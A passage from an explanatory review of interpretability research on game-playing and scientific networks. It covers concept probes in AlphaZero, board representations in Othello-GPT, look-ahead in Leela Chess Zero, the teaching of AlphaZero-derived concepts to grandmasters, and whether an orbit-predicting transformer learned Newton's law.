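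McGrath and colleagues explain why a low probe score doesn't prove that the network lacks a concept. Suppose the network has one unit per square, which becomes active when the player can capture a queen there. The penalty on the probe's weights may make it keep only the squares where such captures are most common, and so miss captures elsewhere. Stockfish's threat score also depends on the value it assigns to each threat, and AlphaZero may assign different values.

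A high score can also be uninformative. Probes could predict each side's piece count at every layer and every stage of training, but the input already lists the pieces. For some other concepts, including Stockfish's scores for threats and for material imbalance (which rewards combinations such as a pair of bishops), the probe's score peaked in an early layer of the trained network and then fell. The network may use this information in an intermediate step and discard it, or it may keep it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The fall for imbalance fits earlier observations that AlphaZero treated imbalance differently than Stockfish did.

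When McGrath and colleagues looked at the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score, they found 12 positions that the probe scored as far more favourable to White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. These errors apparently reflect a real difference between the two programs. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to allow for the coming capture because its search continues until the exchange is over, whereas AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to take the capture into account.

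### What AlphaZero learned first

To relate the concepts to the network's own evaluations, McGrath and colleagues fitted a second kind of model:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is a list of concept values and v̂ is a prediction of the value v that AlphaZero gives the position. When c contained only the differences between the two players' counts of each piece, the fitted weights gave the value of each piece in pawns. After 128,000 training steps, these were close to the values beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth 3 pawns, a rook 5 and a queen 9. When c contained Stockfish's broader concepts, material was the best predictor early in training. King safety, mobility and threats became important at about 32,000 steps.

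The network learned openings soon after piece values. For the first 25,000 training steps, it gave all opening moves roughly equal probability. Over the next 35,000 steps, it adopted the standard ones. For example, its four most probable replies to White's king's-pawn opening, 1.e4, went from 20% to 80% of the total probability. It refined these choices over hundreds of thousands of further steps. The order makes sense because a good opening is little help to a player who then gives pieces away. The exact timing is less informative because it depends on settings such as how often the program replaces the network that generates its training games.

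Vladimir Kramnik, one of the paper's authors, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 training steps understood material only crudely and lost games through bad exchanges, while the version from 32,000 steps understood material well. At 64,000 steps, the main improvement was in king safety, including attacks based on long-term sacrifices. The version from 128,000 steps was better at judging which attacks would succeed, so it could accept a sacrifice, defend, and win with the extra material. The order Kramnik described agrees well with the order inferred from the fitted weights.

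Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, which win material or the game within a few moves, before it learned slower positional play. To test this, McGrath and colleagues had successive versions play 1,000 games from ten tactical openings and another 1,000 from ten positional ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, the gains were 152 and 123. These differences fit Kramnik's view, but they are small, and the researchers call them circumstantial evidence.

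### Human history and repeated training runs

AlphaZero's choice of first move changed in the opposite direction from that of human players. McGrath and colleagues measured this with entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible first move. If all 20 moves are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits. If a player always makes the same move, it is zero. AlphaZero started at 4.32 bits and ended at 2.86 on average. In recorded human games, the entropy was only 0.33 bits between 1400 and 1800, when nearly everyone opened with 1.e4, and it had risen to 1.87 bits by the end of the twentieth century.

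This comparison is weak evidence about whether chess has a natural order of discovery. The archive has only 135 games from before 1800, and most recorded players were fairly expert, whereas AlphaZero's record begins with random moves. AlphaZero's training also adds noise to its move choices, which keeps unusual openings in its games.

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random weights and compared the networks' replies in the Ruy Lopez opening. Two networks gave the Berlin Defence probabilities of 93% and 89%. The other two gave it less than 8% and strongly preferred the more traditional pawn move to a6. Grandmasters consider the two replies about equally good. AlphaZero's preference depended on its random starting weights, so a player who had seen only one of these networks might have wrongly concluded that it had shown which reply was better.

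By contrast, the what–when–where plots from a second training run closely matched those from the first. The concepts therefore seem to reflect something about chess, or at least about learning chess with this kind of network, while a preference for one of two equally good openings may be due to chance.

### What a probe can't show

Most of the scores stopped rising halfway through AlphaZero's network, which suggests that the later layers were choosing moves or computing things that weren't on the researchers' list of concepts. McGrath and colleagues tried to find some of these with nonnegative matrix factorization, which breaks activations down into a few recurring patterns without using labels. In an early layer, one pattern seemed to represent how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. But they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers, and Schut and colleagues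 tried to address this by looking for concepts without human names.

A probe can also read information that the network doesn't use. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which models encoded properties of language that their training task didn't require. Or the probe may detect something that tends to accompany the concept, rather than the concept itself. McGrath's controls show that training made the concepts easier to read, but they can't rule out either possibility.

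An experimenter could change a concept in the position and see whether the network's move changes, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. If a queen stands between its own king and an enemy rook, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so the change affects at least two concepts. An experimenter could instead alter the activations directly, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this may push the network into a state it would never reach by itself, where its output may mean little.

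### A board inside an Othello network

Othello was a better game for trying this. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs all over the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict legal Othello moves from a list of the moves so far. The network, called Othello-GPT, received only symbols for the 60 squares that players can move to. They did not give it the board, the rules or any information about which squares were next to each other. AlphaZero's input, by contrast, includes the position of every piece.

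Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check whether it had memorized its training games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

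The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the figure of about 27% for an untrained network. A small nonlinear probe got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. Such a probe could in principle work out the board itself from a record of the moves, but the same kind of probe got about 26% of the squares wrong on the untrained network, so training had made the board much easier to read.

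Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT encodes the board nonlinearly, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler, linear encoding. The network represents discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A black disc is therefore "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so a linear probe for black discs would need a positive weight for "mine" on one turn and a negative weight on the next, which fixed weights can't provide. When Nanda and colleagues trained the probe to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, its best accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.

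The earlier linear probes failed because the researchers had tested for slightly the wrong concept. Some of the concepts that scored low in AlphaZero could have the same problem. AlphaZero and Leela receive a board already described from the point of view of the player to move, whereas Othello-GPT learned this description during training.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT used its internal board by editing that board. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer because those layers could otherwise restore the original board from unedited information. If the network used the board, its predictions should match the legal moves in the edited position.

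Nanda and colleagues did the same with a simple addition,

x′ = x + αd

where x is the list of activations, d is the direction that the linear probe had learned for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the change. They also tried erasing discs. In each of 1,000 test positions, they took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and then counted the wrong moves and the missing ones.

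| Edit | Average errors with no change to the activations | Average errors with Li's method | Average errors when adding a direction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The network's predictions changed almost exactly as the rules of Othello require, even for edited boards that no legal game could produce. The network therefore can't have been recalling similar positions from its training. The AlphaZero probes lacked this causal evidence. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the Othello work a compelling example of a network that represents a changing external state, which seems right for the board itself.

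The network may not always work out the board first and then read the legal moves from it. Nanda and colleagues compared the layers at which the complete board and the correct list of moves first appeared. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appeared first, and this happened more often towards the end. With few empty squares left, a shortcut that ignores most of the board may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal representation of the board still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task, only some of which need the whole board.

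According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe can read the board even from an Othello network with a single layer, so being able to read the board easily doesn't show how elaborate the network's computation is. The amount of training data probably also affects how accurately a probe can read the board. When Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on roughly 110,000 games between human players instead of 20 million random ones, 5% of its top predictions were illegal, and the best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of the squares wrong.

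### Looking ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Because a chess network receives the current board as input, the more interesting question is whether it also represents future board positions. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied this in Leela, an engine that combines a network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. They removed the search and used only the network's immediate move probabilities. The network alone still plays at a rating of more than 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

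The version of Leela they studied is a transformer with 15 layers. It has a list of activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model has one for each word. Attention heads pass information between the squares. Each head has a 64 × 64 table of 4,096 weights that determine how much information each square receives from every other square.

Jenner and colleagues used puzzles with a single winning line. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. The researchers call these the first, second and third moves. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, since these were more likely to require looking ahead.

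Their main method was activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replacing one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered board. If the probability of the winning move fell sharply, the original activations had contained information the network needed.

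In the early layers, the altered square mattered most, and in the last layers, the square where the first move lands did. In between, the most important square was often the one where the third move would land, which is h4 in the example. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, which is enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to about 37%.

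Jenner and colleagues next looked for the heads that carried this information, and head 12 in layer 12 stood out. It often passed information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first, where the network uses it to choose a move. They set to zero the single entry in the head's attention table that links those two squares. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

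Another experiment makes it more likely that h4 matters because the network considers what happens after a rook arrives there, and not because the square looks dangerous in the current position. Leela has many heads that connect squares a knight, bishop or rook move apart. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from its landing square, except back to the square the rook came from. This should hide the consequences of the move but not the move itself. In 60% of the puzzles, it lowered the log odds of the winning first move by at least 1.5. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect.

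Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to find the landing square of the third move. Given the landing square t of the first move, it scores every square y by

score(y) = (U h_y)·(V h_t) + c

where h_y and h_t are the activations at the two squares, and U, V and c come from training. The square with the highest score is the prediction. After layer 12 the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a copy of Leela with random weights.

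These results are strong for the puzzles tested, but the puzzles were unusual. In 83% of them, the first two moves landed on the same square, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original collection. The effects were weaker in the tested puzzles without this pattern. Jenner and colleagues don't suggest that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they don't know the exact procedure it uses. They followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares several lines, as a search would.

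### Longer lines and different puzzles

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer puzzles. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the first move in most types of puzzle. A probe also found the landing square of the seventh move more often than in a random network, though its accuracy was low. Cruz thinks this is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

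Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Altering squares that mattered for one line often made Leela choose the other. A network that considers both lines would be expected to do this, but one that scores moves by rules of thumb might also switch if the alteration lowered the score of its first choice. The result is weaker evidence of search than the patching results are of look-ahead.

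Cruz's most important finding for the original claim is that the mechanism depends heavily on the type of puzzle. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Head 12 in layer 12 was the most important head when the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed and the third move landed elsewhere. It mattered less in other types of puzzle. When all three moves landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. Some heads also behaved differently when checkmate was near. Leela may therefore look ahead using several partly separate methods, with the head that Jenner and colleagues found belonging mainly to one of them.

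### Solutions that the network discards

Looking ahead correctly also doesn't guarantee the right move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer, by removing the contributions of all later layers and passing the result to the network's output stage. In a tournament between these shortened networks, the rating rose from 351 for the bare input to 1,055 partway through and 2,268 for the full network. Most of the later gain came in the last few layers.

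The late layers also made some move choices worse. In many puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, a shortened network chose the winning move and the full network didn't. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the full network solved. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate. In 97% of cases, the full network's own value output was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move it chose, so it had not simply misjudged the positions.

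A weak shortened network could find the right move without looking ahead, since the early layers favor captures and checks and most of these puzzles begin with one. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could still read the future move. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects, partly because the winning move started with a lower probability. Look-ahead thus appeared to work, but something later in the network overrode its result.

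Sandmann and colleagues think this was a learned preference for safe play. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network chose a quiet move instead. Its late layers increasingly favoured concepts such as king safety over more aggressive ones. When the researchers changed the activations to counter these preferences, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

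That is good evidence that the preference can decide the move, but weaker evidence that it caused all of these errors, because making a network more aggressive should help with puzzles that require sacrifices, whatever caused the original mistakes. Still, the results limit what a player or researcher can infer from Leela's moves alone, since the network may avoid a sacrifice even though its earlier layers have already identified the sacrifice as winning.

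## New chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

A probe can only find a concept that someone has already defined. Schut and colleagues wanted to learn things from AlphaZero that chess players don't yet know. Their example of this kind of knowledge is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game of Go against Lee Sedol, a very strong move that surprised Lee and the commentators. They extracted directions from AlphaZero's activations without specifying what the directions should mean, discarded those that seemed useless or familiar, made puzzles from some of the rest and gave the puzzles to four grandmasters.

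The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represent each concept by a concept vector v, a direction in the activations z of one layer. As with a linear probe, the weighted sum v·z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. The method therefore misses any concept that the network encodes nonlinearly.

### From a preferred line to a concept vector

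The positions came from AlphaZero's own games. To find difficult ones, Schut and colleagues compared two versions of the program that were 75 Elo points apart and kept positions in which the two preferred different moves. The difference between such versions is probably something AlphaZero learned late in training.

In each position, the tree search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rates lower or visits less often. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that were about equally good, since the choice between those may be arbitrary. For the other pairs, they looked for a vector that solves

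minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every t ≤ T

Here z⁺(t) is the list of activations t moves into the preferred line, z⁻(t) is the list for the inferior line, and T is the length of the lines. The constraints require the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the inferior one at every step. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, makes most of the weights zero, as in McGrath's probes. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. If a concept matters only to the player carrying out the plan, the constraints cover only every second position.

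As written, the formula has a trivial solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint and has zero weight. To exclude it, the calculation must require a minimum gap between the two sides of each constraint. The example below uses a gap of 1.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. After one move they are (2, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 1.5) in the inferior one. After two moves they are (3, 2) and (1, 1). The differences are (1, −0.5) and (2, 1), so the weights must satisfy

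v₁ − 0.5v₂ ≥ 1 and 2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1

The solution with the lowest total weight is v = (1, 0), with a weight of 1. The vector (1.5, 1) also satisfies both conditions, but its total weight is 2.5.

Another inferior line leaves the preferred line after one move and reaches (2.5, 1) after two. This adds the condition 0.5v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1. The old solution gives only 0.5, so it fails, and the vector with the smallest total weight is now (1.2, 0.4), with a total of 1.6. Schut and colleagues added many such branches at different depths because, in a real layer with thousands of activations, a single comparison between two lines leaves far too many vectors that fit.

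To choose which layers to search, Schut and colleagues collected each layer's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games, then counted the independent directions in each set (its rank). In the last layer of the network's main body, AlphaZero's games had 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In a layer of the part that produces move probabilities, the numbers were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw boards had almost the same number of directions, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for people, so AlphaZero's positions were not more varied to begin with. The researchers took this as evidence that AlphaZero has concepts people lack, and searched these two layers. The evidence is only suggestive, because an extra direction may not correspond to an idea a player could use.

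### Teaching a weaker network

Many of the vectors found this way would apply to only a single position or represent something trivial. The teachability filter tests whether a vector helps another network play better.

For each vector, the researchers searched for prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from an inferior one. They divided these at random into training and test positions. As a student they used an earlier saved version of AlphaZero, choosing the latest one that agreed with the fully trained teacher on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. Training then minimized

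loss = Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

over the training positions x. The KL divergence is zero when teacher and student give every move the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. If the student afterwards chose the teacher's move more often in the test positions, it had learned something that carried over to new positions.

Schut and colleagues also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because any lessons from a stronger player might help. Students learned much more from the prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of them, a student did as well on the test positions as a version of AlphaZero trained with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. But the prototypes also improved the student's play in randomly chosen positions more than training on random positions did. They seem to improve chess play generally, which makes it harder to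 say that the student acquired one particular idea.

This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute this to how they chose the student network, so the filter may have mostly removed ideas that even early versions of AlphaZero had, rather than ideas that no network could learn.

### Measuring novelty

The novelty filter asks whether a vector is easier to rebuild from activations on AlphaZero's games or on human games. Its score is

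min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

where the h's are the main directions in the activations for human games, the a's are those for AlphaZero's games, and the computer picks the β's and γ's that leave the smallest error. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), and each set has one main direction, horizontal for the human games and vertical for AlphaZero's. The human direction can reproduce only the 0.6, leaving an error of 0.8² = 0.64. AlphaZero's direction leaves 0.6² = 0.36. The novelty score is 0.28, and a positive score counts as new.

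Both sums use the same number of directions, because AlphaZero's larger set would otherwise have an advantage. Schut and colleagues varied this number and kept a vector only if its score was positive every time. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the teachability filter. About 24 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass that filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The filter is not very strict, since it lets almost three quarters through, and the comparison favours AlphaZero. The vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games should rebuild them better than directions from human games. Human games are also an imperfect record of what people know. A strong player may understand an idea that rarely appears in games because opponents avoid it. Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty in chess is partly subjective, and argue that any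 description in words will make a new concept sound familiar, since the words already have meanings.

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

One of the concepts taught to the grandmasters shows how hard this judgement is. In one of its puzzles, taken from the opening, White has to choose a square for a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, then retreats it to e3 anyway when Black attacks it with a pawn move to h6.

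The only lasting difference is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of its starting square in front of where the king will castle. In the main line AlphaZero calculated, this matters four moves later, when White gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, or 9 points for 6 by the usual count. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would be lost if the pawn were still on its starting square.

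Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move to d2, and some moves later can offer a pawn by advancing it from in front of White's own king. The grandmaster understood the idea after studying AlphaZero's analysis, but called the pawn advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues say the concept seems to involve using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to reach longer-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. That would describe a lot of strong chess. They concede that the link between the two puzzles may not be obvious. They looked for clues by graphing the vector's connections to known concepts, and found links to White's control of space and to recapturing pieces. These fit the puzzles but don't explain what makes them examples of one idea.

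Even a good idea may not spread among players if its benefit is this hard to see. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, a 2025 study of whether people pass on strategies found by machines, argues that a strategy can change what people do only if they can easily recognize that it is better.

### The grandmasters' results

The four players had all held world championship titles and ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. The journal version keeps them anonymous. Each player received three or four concepts, with no overlap between players, for a total of 13.

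In the baseline phase, a player tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. In the learning phase, the player saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations. The test phase used new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the baseline and test phases at random, and they never told the players which puzzles shared a concept or what a concept was supposed to be. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

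| Grandmaster | Baseline | Test | Change in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The published table gives the last player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16.)

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the teaching and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. They did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two. On the concept with the queen sacrifice, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. The players' comments were mostly admiring, though one called the positions very complicated and another said a solution was hard to spot even after seeing it.

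Schut and colleagues call the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. There were eight gains, three ties and two losses, which added up to 11 extra puzzles. The least variable scores that fit those results are five gains of two, three gains of one and two losses of one, and even these give a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain would still be more than twice that. But the calculation treats the concepts as independent, although only four people supplied the answers. If each player's score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all four would have risen one time in 16.

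### Other reasons the scores might rise

Even if the improvement is real, it might not come from learning the concepts. The study had no comparison group that took both tests with no lessons or with different ones. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player knows that the natural move is often wrong and that a slow, odd-looking one may be right, and that alone could help with the new puzzles.

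Schut and colleagues raise this possibility. They reply that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas and should be harder to influence in this way than weaker players. This is reasonable, but the players had found only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves before the lessons, so they had room to benefit from a general hint. A better test would show some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles during the learning phase, then compare them with players taught the concepts. The researchers ran this kind of comparison for the student network, using random positions, but chose to use the grandmasters' limited time to try more concepts.

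Work on machine teaching outside chess shows why the missing comparison group matters. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a standard called ultra-strong machine learning, which a system meets only if its explanations help people perform better than they could by themselves. The grandmasters' results can't show this, because nobody measured how they would have done by studying the puzzles alone. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who learned by themselves with people who received explanations written by a language model or an expert. Everyone trained on electrical circuits and then tried related problems in two other domains. The study concluded that the machine-written explanations were not yet enough to teach people the strategy, although they had scored well on automatic measures of quality.

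The scoring is also weak, because a player who chose a different but equally good move from AlphaZero's received no credit, and a player who learned to imitate AlphaZero's choices would score higher without playing better. McGrath's repeated training runs had shown that AlphaZero's choice between two good openings can depend on its random starting weights. In some puzzles, AlphaZero's move seems to be the only good one. For example, most players would capture a pawn in one puzzle and continue attacking the king, but according to Schut and colleagues, only a queen retreat, followed by regrouping on the other side of the board, keeps White's advantage. Researchers could check whether players improved by using an independent engine to compare the strength of their moves on every puzzle before and after the lessons, as Shin and colleagues did for professional Go.

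It is also hard to say what the players learned, because nobody stated the concepts. Schut and colleagues taught with examples to avoid errors that a written explanation might introduce, and chess coaches often teach with themed puzzles. But four examples can have many things in common, so a grandmaster may have learned something other than what the vector represents. Examples can also be a poor way to teach. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* cites an experiment by Muggleton and colleagues in which people could not reliably infer a concept from examples, but could apply it to new cases once they had a definition that a program had learned.

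Schut, Tomašev and colleagues called the result an important first milestone in using AI to advance human knowledge in their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They are more careful in the journal version, where they call it a "proof of concept" and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study. They also call the human study preliminary in a summary on the website of Schut's research group at Oxford. These descriptions are fair, because the study shows that researchers can use a network's activations to produce puzzles that the world's best players find instructive, but does not yet show that the players learned 13 new concepts.

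Outsiders can't repeat the extraction exactly, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. But Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles they used, so another team could give them to strong players with a proper comparison group.

### Extracting concepts from other systems

Later researchers have extended parts of the method, mostly without teaching the concepts to people. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, applied the comparison between good and inferior lines to Leela, whose network is public. Poupart trained a sparse autoencoder instead of solving a separate problem for each vector. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time, much as Olshausen and Field's algorithm rebuilt images. Training pushed some features to take the same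 values in both lines and others to be active in only one, so the second group should contain whatever distinguishes a good plan.

The separation worked poorly. A linear probe that used the distinguishing features to tell good lines from inferior ones had an F1 score of 0.57, while the shared features, which should have been useless for this, scored 0.54. (F1 combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and random guessing between two equally common classes gives 0.5.) Poupart illustrated the method with hand-picked features that seemed to concern piece safety and rook threats, ideas every player knows. The work shows that the approach can run on an open system, but it gives little support to the claim that such systems contain new concepts.

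It is also unknown how far AlphaZero's concepts apply outside ordinary chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues analysed only standard positions. It examines a different network, which plays standard chess at a rating of about 2750 without search but drops towards amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start in shuffled positions. If an AlphaZero concept stopped working in Chess960, it might depend more on familiar arrangements of pieces than its prototypes suggest.

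*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) finds motifs without looking inside an engine. Its method, BinProp, has a language model write short programs that return yes or no for a position, such as whether the player to move is ahead in material. BinProp runs each program on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. It keeps a program if the rate of yes results is more than one percentage point higher for the winning positions, unless the program overlaps too much with a better one. Material advantage holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. After 100 rounds, the remaining programs form a list of motifs that can explain why an engine ranks one move above another.

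Because each motif is an explicit rule, Press and Golubev could test it on positions the language model had not seen. Some positions came after the better move with its advantage intact, some came after a worse move, and some came after the better move but a later mistake had lost the advantage. The third group exposes rules that fit by accident, such as one that only checks whether Black has a pawn on d6. A motif's score is its accuracy on its worst group. With the language model Fable 5, the average score was 0.03 when the model simply proposed explanations and 0.30 with BinProp. BinProp improved the scores of all eight models they tried, in both chess and Go.

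Sets of motifs with higher scores also matched Stockfish's choice between two continuations more often, with a correlation of 0.66. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and chose BinProp's 60% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 48.5% to 71%, so the preference could be due to chance.

BinProp's motifs have written definitions, which Schut's concepts lack, so anyone can check whether a motif holds in a position. Most of the motifs are familiar, such as material advantage and having two bishops against one. A few are more unusual, including one that compares how many of each side's legal moves risk losing the piece that moves. Press and Golubev did not test whether any motif was new to strong players, or whether studying one improved their moves. The motifs also may not match an engine's internal computations, because the language model writes them without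 seeing the engine's activations.

A short list of motifs may also leave out what a player needs to carry out a plan. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) turned engines' strategies into written descriptions and tested them with human players and language models. They found natural language promising for teaching strategy, but reported that descriptions made only of concepts had limitations. They also concluded that tests should include opponent replies outside the main line. Because they found limits to using language models as judges in place of people, a larger successor to the grandmaster study would still need human players.

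## Testing the method in sciences where the answer is known

The concepts taken from AlphaZero are hard to check because nobody has a complete theory of good chess. Planetary motion has an established theory, so researchers can train a network on orbits and check whether it contains the law that produced them. In biology, they can compare what they find in networks with databases of known protein parts and with experiments that reduce the activity of single genes.

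### A network that predicts orbits

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a force between the two bodies,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's geometry is enough to predict an orbit, but Newton's law also applies to many other problems.

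In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network received the planets' positions at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network picked a bin much as a language model picks the next word. On new solar systems, its predictions had an r² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating each planet's last position, which works fairly well because planets move little between steps.

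Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics by training it a little further on new tasks and looking at how it generalized. In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up the system's state, which determines everything else. A network that organizes orbits by state should therefore give similar answers for similar states, even on a task it has learned from few examples. The researchers call this test an inductive bias probe, after the term for a learner's tendency to prefer some generalizations when the data allow several.

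The researchers made 100 small data sets, each with 100 examples of some simple function of the state, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the force law directly. They trained the network to output the force on each planet in our own solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions elsewhere were poor. Next they trained it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to relate its predictions to the masses and the distance. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

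F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

This formula doesn't contain the distance, so doubling the distance would leave the force unchanged instead of dividing it by four. The inner cosine is always between −1 and 1, which keeps the outer one between 0.54 and 1. The force could therefore never vary by more than a factor of 1.9, although the planets' masses alone varied by a factor of up to 10,000.

The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when the researchers gave the true state to a simple model that copies the nearest known examples. The search itself was therefore not at fault, and the network had not learned to use Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. Its predictions may instead have been too poor to follow any short formula, in which case the search would fit a different chance pattern each time.

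A possible objection is that the network couldn't infer the size of the force from the orbits alone. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is proportionally harder to move, so its mass barely affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by supplying two correct force values from every test system, after which only the distance varied. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which visibly move each other. The formula for that network was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, in which the force at least falls with distance, but at the wrong rate.

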